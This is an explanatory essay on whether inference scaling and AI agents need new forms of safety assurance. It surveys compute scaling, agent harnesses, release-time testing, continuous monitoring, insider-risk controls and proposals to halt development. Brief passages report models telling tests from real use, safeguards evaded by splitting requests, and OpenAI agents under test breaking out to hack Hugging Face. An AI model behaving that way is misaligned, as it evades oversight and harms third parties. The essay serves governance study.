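# Do inference scaling and AI agents require new forms of assurance?

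## Inference compute, agents and assurance

Inference scaling means improving an AI system's performance by using more computing power while the system runs, rather than during training. An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, taking actions and reacting to their results. Both have grown quickly since 2024, and much of what AI systems can now do depends on them. Most safety testing, and much AI law, developed around a simpler case, in which a developer tests a trained model once and then releases it. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether this approach still gives good grounds for confidence, or whether long-running systems with tools need new kinds of monitoring, testing and outside assessment.

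### Training and inference

A modern AI model is a large neural network, made of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, determine the model's output for a given input. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. The weights then stay fixed until the developer changes them. Using the trained model is called inference, and the computing power this takes is called inference compute.

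Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They write a reply one token at a time, and each token requires another round of computation. The number of tokens is therefore a rough measure of inference compute, and testers usually limit an attempt by setting a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write.

The simplest way to use more tokens is to have the model write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A system without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube". A reasoning system first considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and chose the coffee bean.

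How much is extra inference worth, compared with extra training? Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offered a rule of thumb drawn from earlier studies of the trade-off:

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If a model trained with 10²⁴ operations is given 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) more inference compute than usual, the formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ operations. Ord warned against relying on the formula because the benefit varies so much by task. It is largest for tasks with objectively checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics and programming, and for tasks that take people a long time. Many techniques also reach a point where more compute doesn't improve performance.

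Ord also distinguished between using the extra compute at deployment, when a customer pays for longer reasoning on a particular problem, and using it in training, when a developer runs a model at great length to produce high-quality material and then trains the next model on it. The distinction matters for safety testing because, before release, testers can find abilities that have been trained into the weights, but they will miss abilities that appear only when a user pays for a very long run unless they pay for one too.

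### One long attempt or many short ones

A user can apply a large token budget serially or in parallel. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 article from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, describes the serial approach as one long run in which an agent can explore and fix its mistakes. The parallel approach splits the same budget across several shorter attempts, in the hope that one succeeds.

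If an agent attempts a task k times, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and the chance that all k succeed is pᵏ. Developers call these measures pass@k and pass^k, and they diverge quickly as k increases. Anthropic's 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, which has only a 42% chance of succeeding in all of three attempts. By the first formula, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The 42% matters more to a firm that answers customers with an agent, and the 98% to an attacker who needs to break into a computer network only once.

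This has limits. Someone has to pick out the good answer, either by running a check or by taking the most common answer. And when p is low, success takes many attempts. At p = 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, while at p = 0.01% it takes almost 7,000 attempts to reach even odds. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) explains that this is why parallel methods level off at practical budgets once the easy problems are solved, since each further problem often takes exponentially more compute.

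Serial computation avoids that limit when later steps can build on earlier ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) compared two ways of running Google's Gemma 3 model on a long, many-turn task. In one, the model wrote a chain of thought at each turn. In the other, it wrote none but produced enough separate answers to use about the same number of tokens, and the researchers took a majority vote. Voting improved performance only marginally, far less than the chain of thought did. The result doesn't apply to every kind of work, since parallel sampling has done well in mathematics and common-sense reasoning. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) starts from a 2023 comparison that favoured parallel sampling, on the grounds that the models of the time could not correct their own earlier solutions.

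A model's score depends on how much inference compute it is allowed, so AISI argues that testers should report a capability curve, which plots the score against that compute. In AISI's own tests of hacking skill, models solved some tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more.

### How a model becomes an agent

A model on its own only turns text into more text. A developer makes it an agent by adding a harness, which is the software, instructions, tools and permissions that connect the model to the world. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a small job through the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

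The user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project to its readers. The harness adds this request to a longer prompt that includes a list of the available tools, a description of the agent's permissions, and the name of its working folder, then sends the prompt to the model. The model returns a short piece of reasoning and a request for a tool call, in this case a command that prints the README's current contents. Nothing happens on the user's machine until the harness has the computer run the command. The harness then adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model can now use the README's text to request an edit, receive the result, and so on. The loop stops when the model returns a message to the user instead of another tool call. In Bolin's example, the user then complains that the diagram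 lacks a bike shed, and the loop starts again with the entire history in the prompt.

Bolin notes that one request may take this loop through hundreds of tool calls, enough to exhaust the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version and continues. Agents therefore use a lot of serial inference compute. Researchers describe an agent's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

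The harness greatly affects the result. UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of 2026 course slides, reports that the software company LangChain raised an agent's score on a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks from 52.8 to 66.5 by changing only the harness. The largest gain came from requiring the agent to run its checks, whereas the earlier version had only reread its code and stopped. Anthropic therefore treats a test of an agent as a test of the harness and model together.

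Harnesses also determine what an agent can damage. Codex runs commands from its own command-line tool in a sandbox that limits access to files and the network. Tools that a user adds from elsewhere run outside that sandbox and have to enforce their own limits. Two customers can therefore give the same model very different levels of access.

Experts have not agreed on what distinguishes an agent from a chatbot. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports from a workshop of more than 40 specialists that some definitions stress the use of tools, while others stress planning or continual learning. It recommends treating agency as a matter of degree. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) identifies the main difference for safety as agents' ability to act, with direct effects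 on the systems they connect to.

### What assurance is

Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The term comes from accountancy, as the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) explains. Engineers use a stricter form called an assurance case, which states claims and supports them with argument and evidence. It is the central idea in the ISO/IEC/IEEE international standard *Systems and software engineering. Systems and software assurance. Concepts and vocabulary* (2019). If a company claims that its programming agent will not send customer data outside the firm, it can offer test results and network logs as evidence, but it also has to argue that the tests resemble the agent's real work closely enough to support the claim.

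Several neighbouring words often stand in for assurance, though each covers only a part of it.

An evaluation tests a system by giving it an input and grading the output. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, including dangerous things, when testers make it try. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) distinguishes this from risk assessment, which sets out in advance what could go wrong, how bad it would be, and how much risk an organisation will accept. Without a risk assessment, no one can tell from a test score whether the system is safe enough.

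Monitoring means observing a system in use. The type that matters most for agents is runtime monitoring, in which people or automated tools review an agent's actions and reasoning while it works, ideally early enough to stop the agent.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits in which independent experts with access to confidential information check leading developers' claims about safety and security, and compare the companies' practices with relevant standards. Entity-based assessment is a type of audit in which outsiders periodically review a company's AI use and safeguards, on a schedule that is not tied to the release of new models.

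Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. Thinks Strategy and Insight's *Public attitudes towards AI assurance* found that most participants were content to know that a certificate existed and wanted no further detail, provided that the issuer was independent and expert. A certificate is only as good as the standard behind it, and the UK government says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance."

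An older edition of the engineering standard does not cover assurance for a service that is operated and managed on an ongoing basis, according to the scope note published by BSI, the British standards body. An agent that works for days on a company's systems looks a lot like such a service.

### Release-time assurance and what it takes for granted

Release-time assurance relies mainly on testing a fixed model once, before public release. A simplified version has five steps, each of which depends on an assumption that inference scaling or agents might make false.

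1. A training-compute threshold picks out the models that need scrutiny. This is a legal trigger based on the number of operations a developer used in training, such as the 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act. It assumes that training compute is a fair proxy for danger, and that a model below the line will not come to perform like one above it. In Ord's words, the aim is "to regulate dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects."

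2. Testers run capability evaluations. They take it that ability is fixed once training ends, and that their budget and harness were good enough to bring it out. They also count on the model behaving under test as it would elsewhere, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use.

3. The developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse some requests and filtering its output. This works best if harm arrives in a recognisable piece of text. Users already get round such safeguards by breaking a harmful request into smaller steps, and an agent's work consists of small steps to begin with.

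4. Managers decide whether to release. The premise is that serious exposure starts at that moment. But developers also practise internal deployment, the use of their own models, including unreleased ones, inside the company, and Brundage and colleagues point out that harm can arise from a model that never reaches an outside customer.

5. The company publishes a report on the tests and safeguards. Readers rely on the findings staying true. According to Brundage and colleagues, changes to the model, the surrounding software or users' behaviour can make a sound conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

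No leading developer works exactly this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists monitoring and updates after deployment as an ordinary stage of development, and the Singapore Consensus includes both validation before deployment and assurance at runtime in its ten principles for managing agents. The dispute is over how much developers can still rely on tests done before release.

### Three questions in one

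Inference scaling and agents require new forms of assurance only if the answer to each of three questions is yes.

Systems that act for hours with little supervision change the risk because they can do things that a chatbot cannot. But inference scaling also limits risk in some ways. Ord observes that if a model needs 100 times as much inference compute per task, its developer can run it on only 1% as many tasks at once, and a thief who steals the weights still has to pay to run it. These limits weaken as the price of a token falls.

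A new risk doesn't require a new form of assurance if existing methods can detect it. Testers can raise their token budgets and try better harnesses while still testing systems before release. Tests can err in both directions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that tests often overstate how useful a system is in practice, while AISI finds that tests with small budgets understate what an agent can do.

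It is unclear whether new methods would catch what the present ones miss, and do so affordably. Tabassi and colleagues note that the expense of serious evaluation already limits who can carry it out. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit might provide, but concede that the two highest are not yet possible.

The word "require" also has weaker and stronger senses. The weakest is good practice, something a competent developer ought to do. A stronger sense is a condition in a company's own policy, such as one of the safety frameworks that twelve companies published or updated in 2025 to set out how they plan to manage risk as their models improve. The strongest is a legal duty with penalties. Evidence that would justify calling a method good practice might fall well short of justifying a legal duty to use it, because a law binds every developer it covers and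 takes a long time to change if the method turns out to be poor.

A legal duty can also leave the method unspecified. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but El Filali and Bedar note that the Act gives little detail on what such an evaluation should contain. A new method could arguably become compulsory under such wording without a new law, once experts regard it as the state of the art.

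## The case for new forms of assurance

A pre-release test shows a developer what a model did with a particular token budget, set of tools and safeguards. A customer or regulator wants to know whether a particular use of the system will be safe for months to come. People who favour new forms of assurance argue that such a test is no longer enough to answer that question, for three reasons: what a model can do depends on how much its users spend on running it, agents turn mistakes into actions, and an agent's behaviour depends on its harness and setting, which can change after the test.

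### Ability depends on spending

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on its reasoning models, made the argument about spending in several talks and interviews in 2026. In the No Priors podcast interview *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), he said that spending $10 million on inference compute for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would have achieved little more than spending $10. A single score described such a model well enough. Current models can do much more with $10,000 than with $10, and still more with $10 million.

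Brown's example of a misleading score is the release of GPT-5.5. Benchmark results put it only a few percentage points ahead of GPT-5.4 on some tests, and for a few hours people doubted that it was much better. But GPT-5.4 had used much more thinking time to get its scores. With equal thinking time, Brown said, GPT-5.5 was well ahead. Running every model until its score stops rising now takes weeks on some benchmarks, so Brown wants testers either to state a budget or to plot the score against compute, which AISI also recommends.

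The same problem affects tests for dangerous abilities. In *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, Brown (2026) called safety evaluations "broken" because testers typically spend less than $100 on them, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million. Most companies' safety frameworks don't settle what budget to use for these tests. In the abstract of *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Brown proposed updating the frameworks "to account for realistic high-compute use".

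Testers could not spend $10 million on every question, so Brown suggested measuring how performance rises with spending, up to a budget they can afford, and extrapolating from there. That might work where the rise is smooth, though Brown acknowledged that there has been little research on it. Testing time is harder to reduce than spending, because the only sure way to learn what an agent can do in a month is to run it for a month. Brown said that OpenAI was releasing a new model every two or three months, so the next model may arrive before anyone has found the limits of the last.

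A mathematical result from 2026 shows how a released model can have an ability that nobody has noticed. An internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. People later steered GPT-5.5, which was already public, to the same disproof by asking it to list possible strategies and then pursue the promising one. Brown guessed that an automatic harness could have tried every strategy for between $1,000 and $100,000, and so found the disproof before OpenAI did. However, nobody ran that experiment, and the people who steered GPT-5.5 already knew that a disproof existed.

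Extra compute helps with only some tasks. Brown pointed out that a model that lacks Abraham Lincoln's birth date won't produce it after a week of computation, but a model can always solve a sudoku by trying enough combinations. The argument is therefore strongest for dangerous tasks on which an attacker can check each attempt. Brown declined to say whether companies should hold back models they have tested only at low compute budgets.

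### Ord's two scenarios

In February 2025, Ord asked what would happen to AI governance if most new computing power went into inference instead of pre-training. The answer depended on where developers used that computing power. That October, Ord revised the analysis and softened several of its claims in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025).

Suppose first that pre-trained models improve slowly and that new ability comes mainly from running models for longer when customers use them. The first systems to match people at a job might then cost more than the people, which would give researchers and governments time to study them before they spread. High running costs would make stolen or freely downloadable weights less valuable. Users with more money would get better answers. Companies could spread their computing over many smaller sites, which would make it harder for governments to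 track advanced AI by watching the largest data centres. Training-compute thresholds would also become less reliable.

Whether these costs protect anyone depends on how many tasks a user has. Ord approximates the total compute used over a model's life, leaving out constant factors, as

C ≈ N × D + post-training compute + d × N × I

where N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the training data, d the number of questions people ask, and I the number of tokens per answer. Ord's rough figures for a model of GPT-4's class are N = 10¹², D = 10¹³ and I = 10³. Pre-training then takes about 10²⁵ operations and one answer about 10¹⁵. A user who spends 100,000 times the usual amount on a single question needs 10²⁰ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the training run. A company that did the same for ten billion questions would need 100,000 times the training run. High inference costs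 therefore hold back mass use far more than they hold back someone with one important question.

Ord gives this more weight in the October version, adding that a thief who wanted only a few answers, for example about biological weapons, could gain from inference scaling because more models would be good enough. Ord also softens the verdict on training-compute thresholds, from "breaking" that strategy in February to only complicating it in October, because the models with the most training also benefit from extra inference and will probably remain the most capable. Ord suggests, as one remedy, judging models by ability tests that assume a large inference budget.

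In the other scenario, developers use the extra inference to train better models. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself, calling its neural network thousands of times to look ahead through possible moves. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of that search without doing it, which improved the search in the next round. Within 36 hours, the program had overtaken the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, the network could play at professional level with no search at all. Ord said it was unclear whether this would work for language models, and noted in October 2025 that no laboratory had visibly succeeded with it.

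If it did work, a company could make its best model much more capable without anyone outside knowing. The EU's training-compute threshold would cover such a model, but according to Ord, it would require oversight only once the company put the model on the market. Ord therefore wanted companies to disclose what their systems can currently do and how they plan to improve them. He also thought the problem might strengthen the case for regulating companies instead of individual models.

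In this scenario, an ordinary test before release may come too late, after months of use inside the company. Larger test budgets help when customers buy the extra inference, but they do little about this delay.

### How Ord's expectations have fared

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that improvements in AI increasingly came from post-training and inference, but that more compute in initial training also continued to help. Ord had expected the shift towards post-training and inference, but went too far in February 2025 when he wrote that the era of rapidly growing pre-training was coming to a close. He based this on reports that larger training runs were bringing only modest gains.

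Ord was right that laboratories would find ways to use far more inference before performance levelled off. By June 2026, Brown was describing models that could work productively for weeks in a good harness, and AISI had seen scores still rising at very large budgets. The prediction that spending more money would produce better answers has held up for the same reason.

The breathing space Ord hoped for looks short. Brown suggested in a lecture that an ability costing $1 million one year might cost $100 the next. The internal model that first disproved the Erdős conjecture did so on a budget Brown called "dirt cheap", so the first system to reach a new level isn't always expensive. These are an insider's estimates, not backed by published prices. If they are roughly right, expensive tests can show what many people will soon be able to afford, which is partly why Brown recommends them.

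Brown agrees that stolen weights matter less relative to inference compute but insists that securing them "still matters enormously". Ord's point about data centres is unresolved, because the hundreds of billions of dollars of investment that developers have announced could pay for a few giant sites or many smaller ones.

The Erdős result also fits Ord's concern about transparency. OpenAI had a model with that ability before outsiders could use it, and the public found out because the company chose to announce it. Models do their best work only in long runs, so Brown doubts the most extreme version of the training scenario, in which they improve themselves to far beyond human level overnight. Brown expects AI to speed up research gradually, which would leave assessors more time to respond, though perhaps not enough for a yearly review to keep up.

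### Agents turn errors into actions

A system's ability doesn't determine how much harm its mistakes do. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether an organisation should deploy an AI system, breaks down the expected loss from a given kind of failure:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm

A test of a model's answers measures how likely the model is to fail, not how likely a failure is to cause harm. Suppose a chatbot and an agent each make a serious mistake in 1% of jobs. If the chatbot's users catch 19 out of 20 mistakes before acting on them, 0.05% of its jobs end in harm. An agent that pays refunds or deletes files without asking carries out all its mistakes unless something blocks it, so up to 1% of its jobs end in harm, or up to 20 times the chatbot's rate.

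Agents' autonomy also makes it harder for humans to intervene before a failure causes harm, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of the expert survey.

The same formula shows how a company can reduce the risk without improving the model. If the company's server rejects every refund above a set limit, the limit holds whatever the model writes. But a benchmark score doesn't show whether that check exists or works. Srivastava also accounts separately for harm that involves no technical failure, such as misuse, because a more reliable agent may be more useful to a criminal.

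### Conduct depends on the harness and setting

Testers could assess the whole agent instead of the model, which would be an improvement, but the agent changes more often than the model. Brundage and colleagues call this problem configuration drift. A company can switch on a new tool, relax a filter or send some requests to a different model, all without changing the weights, and each change can alter how likely the system is to do harm.

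An assessor also cannot approve the parts one by one and assume that the whole is safe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm when a harness links many of its outputs into a long job. Strong controls, on the other hand, can make a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe to use. Brundage and colleagues add that developers run many versions at once, including internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. A good result for the public product could therefore give a false impression of the company as a whole.

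These arguments show that a company can't infer that a particular use is safe because the model passed its tests, but not that testing before release is useless. A developer could test the finished agent at a large budget, with its real tools and controls, and argue that nothing important will differ in use. To reject that argument, a critic has to claim that budgets, tools and controls change so much after approval that no earlier test stays valid for long. Supporters of reform disagree about this claim, so they want different reforms.

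### Moderate and strong versions

The moderate version keeps approval at release, but testers use several budgets, including very large ones, and companies monitor their agents and repeat some checks. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) describes a light form of this for agents that employees build at work. The company lists everything an agent depends on, such as its model, data sources and permissions. It then sets minimum conditions for use, such as that the agent can reach its sources and produces output in the right format. Automatic checks run on a schedule and after any relevant change, and alert the agent's owner if something fails. These checks are meant to catch breakdowns early, but they can't prove that the agent's work is correct.

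The strong version of the case is that approval should last only as long as the evidence for it, rather than being granted once. In Srivastava's scheme, each piece of evidence carries an expiry date, the exact configuration it applies to, and a list of its dependencies. If a company replaces the software through which its agent pays refunds, the evidence about refund limits lapses, but evidence about an unrelated function can remain valid. The company must then decide whether to restrict the agent, fix it or stop it until new evidence arrives.

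*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) applies the idea to single actions. Software works out what an agent may do from the evidence valid at that moment, within a limit set by the person in charge. If the agent's authority shrinks while it is working, the software can reject a previously permitted action just before it takes effect.

Brundage and colleagues propose certifying whole companies and downgrading a certificate when an important assumption stops holding. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, examine major releases and incidents as they happen, and use automatic monitoring for things that change daily. One precedent is in aviation, where an organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval.

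The moderate and strong versions differ in what happens when nobody knows whether an agent is still safe. Under the moderate version, the agent keeps running until a check finds a problem, while under the strong version it loses permission to run when the evidence runs out, even if nobody has found anything wrong. The strong version gives companies a reason to keep their evidence current, but it could also stop useful systems over trivial changes. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that experts have not agreed on which changes should trigger a new review. The other proposals are also at an early stage. Srivastava says that R-BED has no empirical validation, and Shajari reports evidence from an implementation in only one domain.

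### What the evidence would have to show

If the claims about spending, actions and settings are true, they largely justify the moderate version. The strong version also requires evidence that approvals go out of date quickly and that someone can keep renewing them at an acceptable cost.

| Evidence | Claim it bears on | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at several token budgets | Ability depends on spending | Scores on dangerous tasks keep rising beyond the budgets that developers normally use |
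| Trends in prices and time horizons | Approvals go out of date quickly | Ordinary users can soon afford runs that testers could not |
| Comparisons of model tests with agents' behaviour | Conduct depends on the harness and setting | A model's results are a poor guide to what agents built on it do |
| The agent incidents of 2026 | Agents turn errors into actions | Agents did harm that a careful test before release would have missed |
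| Existing law | Present duties leave a gap | Duties end at release, or take no account of inference compute and tools |
| Trials of runtime monitoring | New methods catch what earlier tests miss | Monitors stop harmful actions in time, without constant false alarms |
| Experience with outside assessors | Continuing approval is workable | Assessors get enough access to keep up with changes, at a bearable cost |

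An incident in which an agent acts harmfully can support either side. If a larger test budget or a properly closed sandbox would have prevented it, the developer needed to use existing methods better. The incident supports a new form of assurance only if no reasonable test before release could have covered its cause.

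## The case against: existing methods suffice, or assurance is the wrong tool

Some security professionals and AI researchers see no need for new forms of assurance because they think companies already know how to control agents but have neglected to do it. Others think that no amount of testing or monitoring can justify confidence in the most advanced systems, so governments should limit what companies build.

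### Monitoring after release is old practice

Assurance has never been wholly static. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework* already covers a system's whole life. Organisations that follow it monitor how a system behaves in production, plan for incidents and changes, and keep a way to switch the system off. Product law took this approach earlier. European rules require makers of medical devices to keep gathering evidence about a device while they sell it, and makers of consumer goods to investigate complaints and recall dangerous products. On this view, an agent whose harness changes after approval is much like an insulin pump that gets a software update.

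However, these rules mostly require monitoring without specifying how to do it. NIST's framework is voluntary, and a company could claim to follow it by reviewing complaints once a week, which would reveal little about an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in one job. Monitoring systems after release is an old idea, but someone still has to work out how to do it for agents.

The best-known defenders of ordinary methods, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, accept part of this reply. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared AI to electricity and the internet and argued that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. But they also want better measurement, and co-wrote a paper, described by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), which suggests that developers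 measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy.

Kapoor and Narayanan, though sceptics, think that testing has to change. In May 2026, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they and three colleagues examined Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Google credited a single prompt, which turned out to be many thousands of lines long, and released neither the code nor the logs. The five concluded that one-off trials of long, realistic jobs are worth running, because benchmarks can't practically cover such jobs, but that the trials need new methodological norms.

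### Treating the model as an insider

Microsoft's chief executive made a more practical version of the argument in October 2026, in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). Nadella notes that engineers can trace what ordinary software does to specific code, but nobody can trace a model's output to specific training data or weights. He therefore wants companies to treat a model like an employee with access to important systems, who may mean no harm but still make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control.

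Companies have decades of experience with such people. They verify each person's identity, restrict their access, log their activity and limit the damage any one person can do. A payroll clerk, for example, might prepare payments but be unable to approve them. An agent doing the same job could have its own login, no permission to release money, a log it can't edit, and a manager who signs off each batch. None of these controls requires anyone to know why the agent did what it did.

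Nadella traces the principle to the 1970s, when security engineers held that a program must not be able to bypass or alter the controls that enforce its permissions. For an agent, this means putting the controls outside the model. If those controls work, the company needs much less evidence about the model itself, because what an agent could do with a $10 million budget matters little when it can't reach anything valuable.

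Several former security officials argue similarly in Johnson (2026), *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. Matt Hartman, formerly of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists steps companies can take now, such as monitoring agents, restricting their permissions and detecting unusual behaviour. He admits that these steps reduce speed and capability, but calls that a familiar trade-off. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argues that the most capable models can't copy themselves and escape, because the machines they need exist essentially only in data centres. That answers the fear of self-copying, but an agent can do damage without moving its weights. In the best-known incident of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents under test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

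The comparison with employees fails where employers rely on people's motives, because most employees want to protect their reputations and fear prison, and agents have neither motive. A thousand copies of one model might also all misread an instruction in the same way at the same time, which a thousand clerks won't do because they differ from one another. *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, an online post, adds that AI combines the hard parts of two security problems, since agents need broad access, as insiders do, and can outnumber the defenders, as outside attackers can. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper that applies personnel security to AI, argues that conventional cyber security is necessary against outside attacks on AI systems but "cannot be the answer to the problem of AI insiders".

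Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, agree with security professionals that OpenAI didn't protect itself adequately and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But they reject the idea that applying 30-year-old security methods to a new domain is enough. They consider controlling agents an unsolved problem and think control will keep pace with ability only if companies and governments invest in it. They want more research, tools that make existing research usable, and organisational standards that make companies adopt those tools.

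They also admit that in their 2025 essay they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The second admission damages the sufficiency argument more than any technical objection does, because known controls protect nobody if companies don't use them. A legal duty or an outside check is one way to get companies to use them. Some experts in Johnson's article also complained about the lack of federal oversight and truly independent review.

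Nadella's essay only partly supports the view that nothing new is needed. "This isn't new!" refers to the practice of managing insiders. But the essay's seven principles include continuous testing of the whole system, validation that doesn't depend on the model under review, and prompt disclosure of incidents, which together closely resemble what supporters of new assurance want. Nadella also calls for new standards where existing ones fall short, and expects more advanced models to need more advanced containment. Microsoft has a commercial interest here too. Nine days after the essay appeared, the company announced new controls for the "agentic insider", according to *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026).

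### The burden on harmless uses

Special duties for agents would also apply to many agents that could do little harm. If every agent needed new evidence whenever its software changed, a shopkeeper whose agent sorts invoices would face the same kind of paperwork as a bank whose agent moves money, with far less benefit.

Kapoor and Narayanan offer a general test for when a government has gone too far. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making law. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification must be. In one of their examples, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. After courts and officials rolled back the restrictions,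 encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

However, most assurance proposals do fairly well on this test. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground with people who are more worried about AI, and they rate voluntary pre-release testing as a mild intervention. Rules can also scale with the damage an agent could do, so that the shopkeeper runs a few automatic checks while the bank needs much more.

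Deciding which agents are low-risk is hard. An agent with a command line and a company's passwords can do serious harm even if its owner only asks it to tidy files. A proportionate rule would therefore have to depend on an agent's permissions as well as its purpose, and an owner can change permissions in a minute. The burden argument is a good reason to exempt agents with little access, but not agents in general.

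### Limiting development instead

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, rejects the idea that better assurance could make the most advanced systems acceptable. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want governments to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades.

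Scher and colleagues start from the opacity of neural networks. Training sets billions of weights automatically, so nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or how it would act in a situation unlike its training. Nor can anyone reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Most industries could tolerate these gaps because engineers learn from accidents, but people might not survive the first serious failure of a system capable of overpowering them. If so, experience with such a system can't provide the evidence needed to justify confidence in it, and Scher and colleagues don't think present methods can provide that evidence any other way.

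Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and some released models already exceed it, including DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ operations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). People could keep using existing models.

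To enforce the limits, governments would locate the world's AI chips and monitor their use. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The coalition would also ban some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take only 10²² in a little over four years and fall below the monitored range.

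Kapoor and Narayanan's May essay gives the best general reply to restrictions of this kind. Controls on nuclear weapons work, to the extent that they do, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and AI has no such physical bottleneck. Its core techniques are widely known, rival states can match leading models within months, and freely downloadable models follow close behind. A policy that relies on a single chokepoint could fail if one breakthrough made training cheap. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society harder to harm, for example by finding and fixing flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids, or by screening orders for synthetic DNA. As a precedent, they point to automatic bug-finding tools, which anyone could download and which for years were better than people at finding certain flaws. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems.

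Scher and colleagues think AI does have a bottleneck, because advanced training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. They also doubt that defence can always keep up. Some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may be cheap to use and very hard to defend against, and even an effective defence may arrive too late.

The agreement would also need a great deal of assurance itself. Inspectors would have to establish where the chips are and whether their owners are using them for training or inference. That is probably easier than predicting a model's behaviour, but still hard, and Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need physical access because remote methods are immature. A halt also wouldn't settle what to do about agents that run on existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can cause catastrophic harm through inference,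 governments must control inference as well as training, which takes more invasive measures. They give this as a reason to act early, but it is also a reason to improve monitoring of existing agents, whether or not a halt happens.

### What inference scaling does to the limits

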